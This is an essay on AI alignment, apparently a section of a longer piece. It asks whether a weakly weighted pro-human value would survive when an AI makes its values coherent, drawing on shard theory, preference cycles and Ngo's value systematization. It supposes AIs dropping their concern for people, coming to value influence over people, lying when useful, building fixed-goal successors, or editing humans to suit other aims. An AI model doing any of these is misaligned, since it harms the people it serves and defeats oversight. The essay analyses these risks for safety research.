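Even a real veto might not survive in a successor. The contracts in *Why Not Subagents?* leave every member at least as well off on average because every member has to agree to them. This applies only to the first of Grace's three routes, in which the agent reforms itself. When developers retrain a model to refuse less often, they don't need the agreement of whatever disposition produced the refusals, and they don't have to offer it anything in return, such as a hospital in exchange for the dam. Competition between systems can also remove the veto without agreement. If customers prefer a system that builds dams without objecting, that system will spread and the veto will disappear.

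## What happens to context-dependent values when a system makes them consistent

A pro-human value may depend on context rather than having a fixed weight or a veto. For example, a system might favour people in nearly every conflict of one kind and ignore them in all the others. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, suggests that most human values are context-dependent.

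In Pope and Turner's theory, a shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have strengthened. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and extends them to similar situations. According to *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?*, by the LessWrong writer Dragon God, shards are more active in situations like the ones that strengthened them. For example, a baby's desire for juice might appear only when the baby sees a certain kind of bottle.

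*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports something similar in a neural network with 3.5 million parameters. Another team had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, always with the cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Both goals had led to the same place during training, so the training record couldn't have shown which one the network would follow when they diverged.

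A maze-solver is much simpler than a language model, and by the end of 2022 shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. But an observer could face the same problem with a pro-human value even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

### Why there is no single weight

Suppose a system faces 1,000 conflicts between people and its other aims, with equal stakes on both sides. In ten of them, it is talking to someone who describes their own suffering, and its pro-human value has a weight of 90 percent. In the other 990, it is ordering supplies for a factory, and the weight is zero. The system favours people only in the ten conversations, so their share of choices is 1 percent.

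If the owner moved the system, unchanged, to a hospital where half of the conflicts came up in conversations like these, people's share would rise to 50 percent. If the same system only ordered supplies, their share would be zero.

Averaging the weights over the 1,000 conflicts gives 0.9 percent, close to the 1 percent in the running example. But if a successor used this average in every situation, people would lose all 1,000 conflicts, including the ten they used to win. Another successor might use the 90 percent weight everywhere, and people would win all 1,000. A third might treat a conversation with a suffering person as a reason to act differently, like Grace's creature that valued red balls more on Tuesdays, and people would win the same ten as before, or 1 percent. All three successors are consistent, but people's share of choices ranges from zero to 100 percent.

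### Coordinating without merging

Dragon God uses "strong coherence" to mean that a system's decisions come close to maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Dragon God argues that humans and other animals don't work this way, and that powerful AIs probably won't either.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes Turner's view that utility is a measuring stick, useful in some situations. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds can use it to avoid plans that would leave them with fewer of both. Turner doesn't think this commits them to one utility function in every context.

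In another discussion, Turner imagined that he cared about dogs and diamonds, and that his concern for dogs made him daydream about them at work. Because the daydreaming made him do worse in life and left him with fewer of both, both concerns would give him a reason to stop. He accepts that many minds made of shards would eventually maximise some expected utility. But he expects them to reject any utility function if they could already see that its results would be absurd, such as filling half the universe with dog-like squiggles and the other half with diamond-like ones. He also thinks an agent would mostly become coherent about situations it expected to meet, because planning for strange ones would waste computing time.

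A system that followed this pattern might no longer pollute a river and then pay to clean it, but still care about people only in conversations. It might not have decided how to treat people in a situation it had never expected, such as being able to dismantle Earth.

Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, asked why the shards wouldn't eventually agree on one explicit utility function that represented them all, which would prevent clashes even in unforeseen situations. He also worried that they might choose a bad function by mistake, since they aren't necessarily very smart, or that competition might force them to choose before they were ready.

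A commenter on Dragon God's posts argued that coherence should spread from any group of cooperating parts, because those parts would pursue their purpose more efficiently than the others could obstruct it. Dragon God replied that the cooperating parts' weights also change with context, so even that group has no fixed utility function. The commenter answered that a system with context-dependent values might still be flexible enough to develop consistent ones.

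Another commenter pointed out that a system could leave its own values alone and build a separate AI with fixed goals. Dragon God doubted that anyone could design such a capable AI, because the only known way to make very capable systems is to train them. The commenter thought future AIs might learn how. This is a particular risk for context-dependent values, because a concern for people that is active only in conversations may be inactive while the system writes down the new AI's goals.

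### Repairing a cycle

Even a single preference cycle can be repaired in several ways. Suppose a system is working on a project and has three options:

- A: finish the project harmlessly, at a higher cost
- B: finish it at a lower cost, with some harm to people
- C: stop

The system prefers B to A because B costs less, A to C because A is better for finishing the project, and C to B because B harms people. These preferences form a cycle, and reversing any one of them removes it.

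| Preference reversed | New ranking | Choice when all three options are available |
|---|---|---|
| C over B | B–A–C | Finish with some harm |
| B over A | A–C–B | Finish harmlessly |
| A over C | C–B–A | Stop |

If all three options are available, only the first ranking leads to people being harmed. If the system could no longer stop, the last ranking would also lead to harm, because it puts B above A.

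Coherence alone doesn't favour any of these repairs. One plausible rule is to reverse the weakest preference. Suppose the system chooses B over A 60 percent of the time, A over C 90 percent, and C over B 55 percent. The last preference, which is against harm, is the weakest, so the system reverses it and finishes the project with some harm. If the pro-human preference is the weakest in every cycle, it goes from deciding one comparison in each cycle to deciding none.

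The system could instead rank the options by their average success. A wins 40 percent of the time against B and 90 percent against C, for an average of 65 percent. B averages 52.5 percent and C 32.5 percent. This ranks them A, B, C, so the system finishes the project harmlessly, even though the preference against harm was the weakest of the three. It would also finish harmlessly if it refused to reverse any preference against harming people and reversed the weaker of the other two. An observer therefore could not tell from the three percentages alone whether the successor would harm anyone, because that also depends on the method the system uses.

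### Value systematization

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes a more radical kind of repair in *Value systematization* (2023). He defines value systematization as learning to represent earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. Less extreme examples include someone who extends their concern from the people around them to a much wider group, or who turns separate worries about damage to nature into an identity as an environmentalist. A child who likes winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements.

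Ngo thinks the process might go roughly like this in an AI:

1. Training gives the AI several values that tend to earn reward. Users approve of some, such as honesty, and approve of others, such as curiosity, only in certain contexts. They dislike others but sometimes reward them by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it.
2. At first the AI behaves acceptably, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of these values.
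3. The AI meets new situations in which its values conflict or don't clearly apply.
4. It adopts a broader value that covers several of the old ones and gives clearer answers. It has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving its existing values and goals.
5. It now treats some of its old values as means to the new one, and drops them when they stop being useful.

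For example, an AI that valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. An AI that valued human morality and coordinating with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents. Even a strong value can disappear this way. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it was useful.

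*Shard Theory*, an introductory page on LessWrong, suggests that moral reflection may change people's values through something like negotiation between shards. Ngo is sympathetic to this picture but adds that negotiation might produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power, so he doubts shard-based arguments that AI is very unlikely to be dangerous.

He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. The two processes can combine to remove a minor value. Suppose a system has 100 values, each of which takes ten lines to describe, and it replaces all but the pro-human value with one principle that takes 20 lines. The pro-human value still takes ten lines, but that is now a third of the description instead of 1 percent, so dropping it would simplify the system's values much more than before.

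### Why a system might keep its old values

Ngo calls his account speculative and gives several reasons why AIs might systematize their values less than people do. Many of his human examples concern morality, where people's urge to systematize is strongest, but people rarely feel a need to unify their tastes in food. Artificial networks are much less limited in size and data than brains, so they may have less need for simplicity. Training usually changes a network's values slowly, and developers may deliberately make those values stable. Simple values may not make the whole system simpler, because pursuing something as broad as total welfare can require complicated strategies.

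One commenter asked why a system that valued three things for their own sake would replace them with a fourth. If the fourth were a good summary of the other three, the system could use it for quick calculations and still check the results against its original values. For example, an agent that loved only Alice and Bob might try to improve the world economy for their sake, without coming to love humanity. The commenter thinks people lose track of the difference between what they value for its own sake and what helps them pursue it, but an ideal agent wouldn't.

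Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that animals suited their surroundings, and his theory changed what that idea meant. In the same way, a broader value could change what counts as lying. Another commenter suggested that a system could deal with conflicts by adding exceptions that give one rule priority in a particular situation. Chess players add exceptions to their rules as they improve, so greater skill doesn't always lead to simpler rules.

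The commenter who gave the example of Alice and Bob also thought it would make sense to delete a value that the others always outvoted, since considering it would waste effort. If the value sometimes won, the system could keep a version that became active only in those cases. A pro-human value that won 1 percent of conflicts would then keep winning the same 1 percent. But the system would have to know every case in which the value could win. If it looked only at conflicts over whole megawatt-hours, it might delete the value before it had to decide about the town's water pump.

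A pro-human value could go through systematization in three ways:

- **It is absorbed into a broader principle.** If the system came to care equally about every agent, and there were 8 billion people and 8 trillion AIs, an equal division of resources would give people about 0.1 percent.
- **It remains as an exception.** The system pursues its new principle but still refuses to harm people in certain situations. People keep roughly what they had, as long as the exception covers the situations that matter.
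- **It becomes the principle.** Ngo thinks "maximizing human flourishing" might be almost as simple for a superintelligence as maximising power. A value that once decided 1 percent of conflicts could then guide everything the system did.

The outcome depends partly on how well the value summarises the others. Concern for people might rarely decide a conflict, but it would still be a good candidate for the principle if it explained why a system values honesty, patience and obedience. A stronger value that had little in common with the rest might be dropped.

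### The same share for something else

A system could also devote the same resources to its pro-human value while people got less of what they wanted. In Soares's fish example, for instance, he would still have spent his $5, but on fish that learned about friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil its desires or leave it to mature alone.

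A small weight makes such substitutions more likely. Suppose a system has set aside a fixed budget for people. It can leave them as they are, which is worth 100 units to its pro-human value and nothing to its other aims. Or it can edit them to suit its other preferences, which is worth only 50 units to the pro-human value but 1 unit to the other aims. With weights of 1 and 99 percent, the totals are:

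- Leave people as they are: 0.01 × 100 = 1
- Edit them: 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.49

The system edits them. With equal weights, it would leave them alone, because that would total 50, while editing them would total 25.5. When the pro-human value has a weight of 1 percent, the system accepts any change that takes less than 99 units from that value for each unit it adds to the other aims. The budget for people stays the same, but the other aims largely determine how the system uses it.

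The value may also have been ambiguous from the start. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI might interpret a preference for "free people getting what they want". It might fulfil people's spiteful and vengeful wishes along with their kind ones, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also copy everyone's brain into a simulation, where the first people to master the environment would become permanent dictators. They offer these as illustrations, and mostly expect that an AI wouldn't acquire such a preference, and would lose it on reflection if it did.

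Christiano thought Soares was making the target look narrower than it is. He said that besides asking people whether they liked its help, an AI could respect their autonomy and existing preferences. Soares answered that people's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might approve of each step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Another participant suggested that an AI could avoid this problem by leaving people alone.

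### Whether kindness survives reflection

Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the debate, thought an AI might begin with a recognisable concern for people and lose it by thinking more carefully about what that concern meant. He compared this to belief in gods. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that people today do nothing for the gods, but people today don't feel they have abandoned a value, because they no longer think the concept describes anything real. Habryka expects ideas such as "existing beings" and "what they want" to change in similarly unpredictable ways. After reflection, he might not favour beings who are alive now over others who could exist instead. An AI might likewise direct its kindness towards an idealised human that few living people resemble.

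Christiano doubted that humans would lose 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings if they had enough time to reflect. He thought Habryka was describing something close to utilitarianism, because most people aren't impartial between beings who exist and beings who might. Habryka said impartiality wasn't the main reason. He expected the concepts themselves to stop making sense, and different minds to replace them with different ones.

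Another participant replied that an AI with any kindness would avoid a process of reflection if it could foresee that the result would horrify it. This is a good reason to expect a dominant pro-human value to survive, provided the AI can foresee the result. The argument is weaker for a value with 1 percent of the influence, because the result might be acceptable, or even preferable, according to the values with the other 99 percent.
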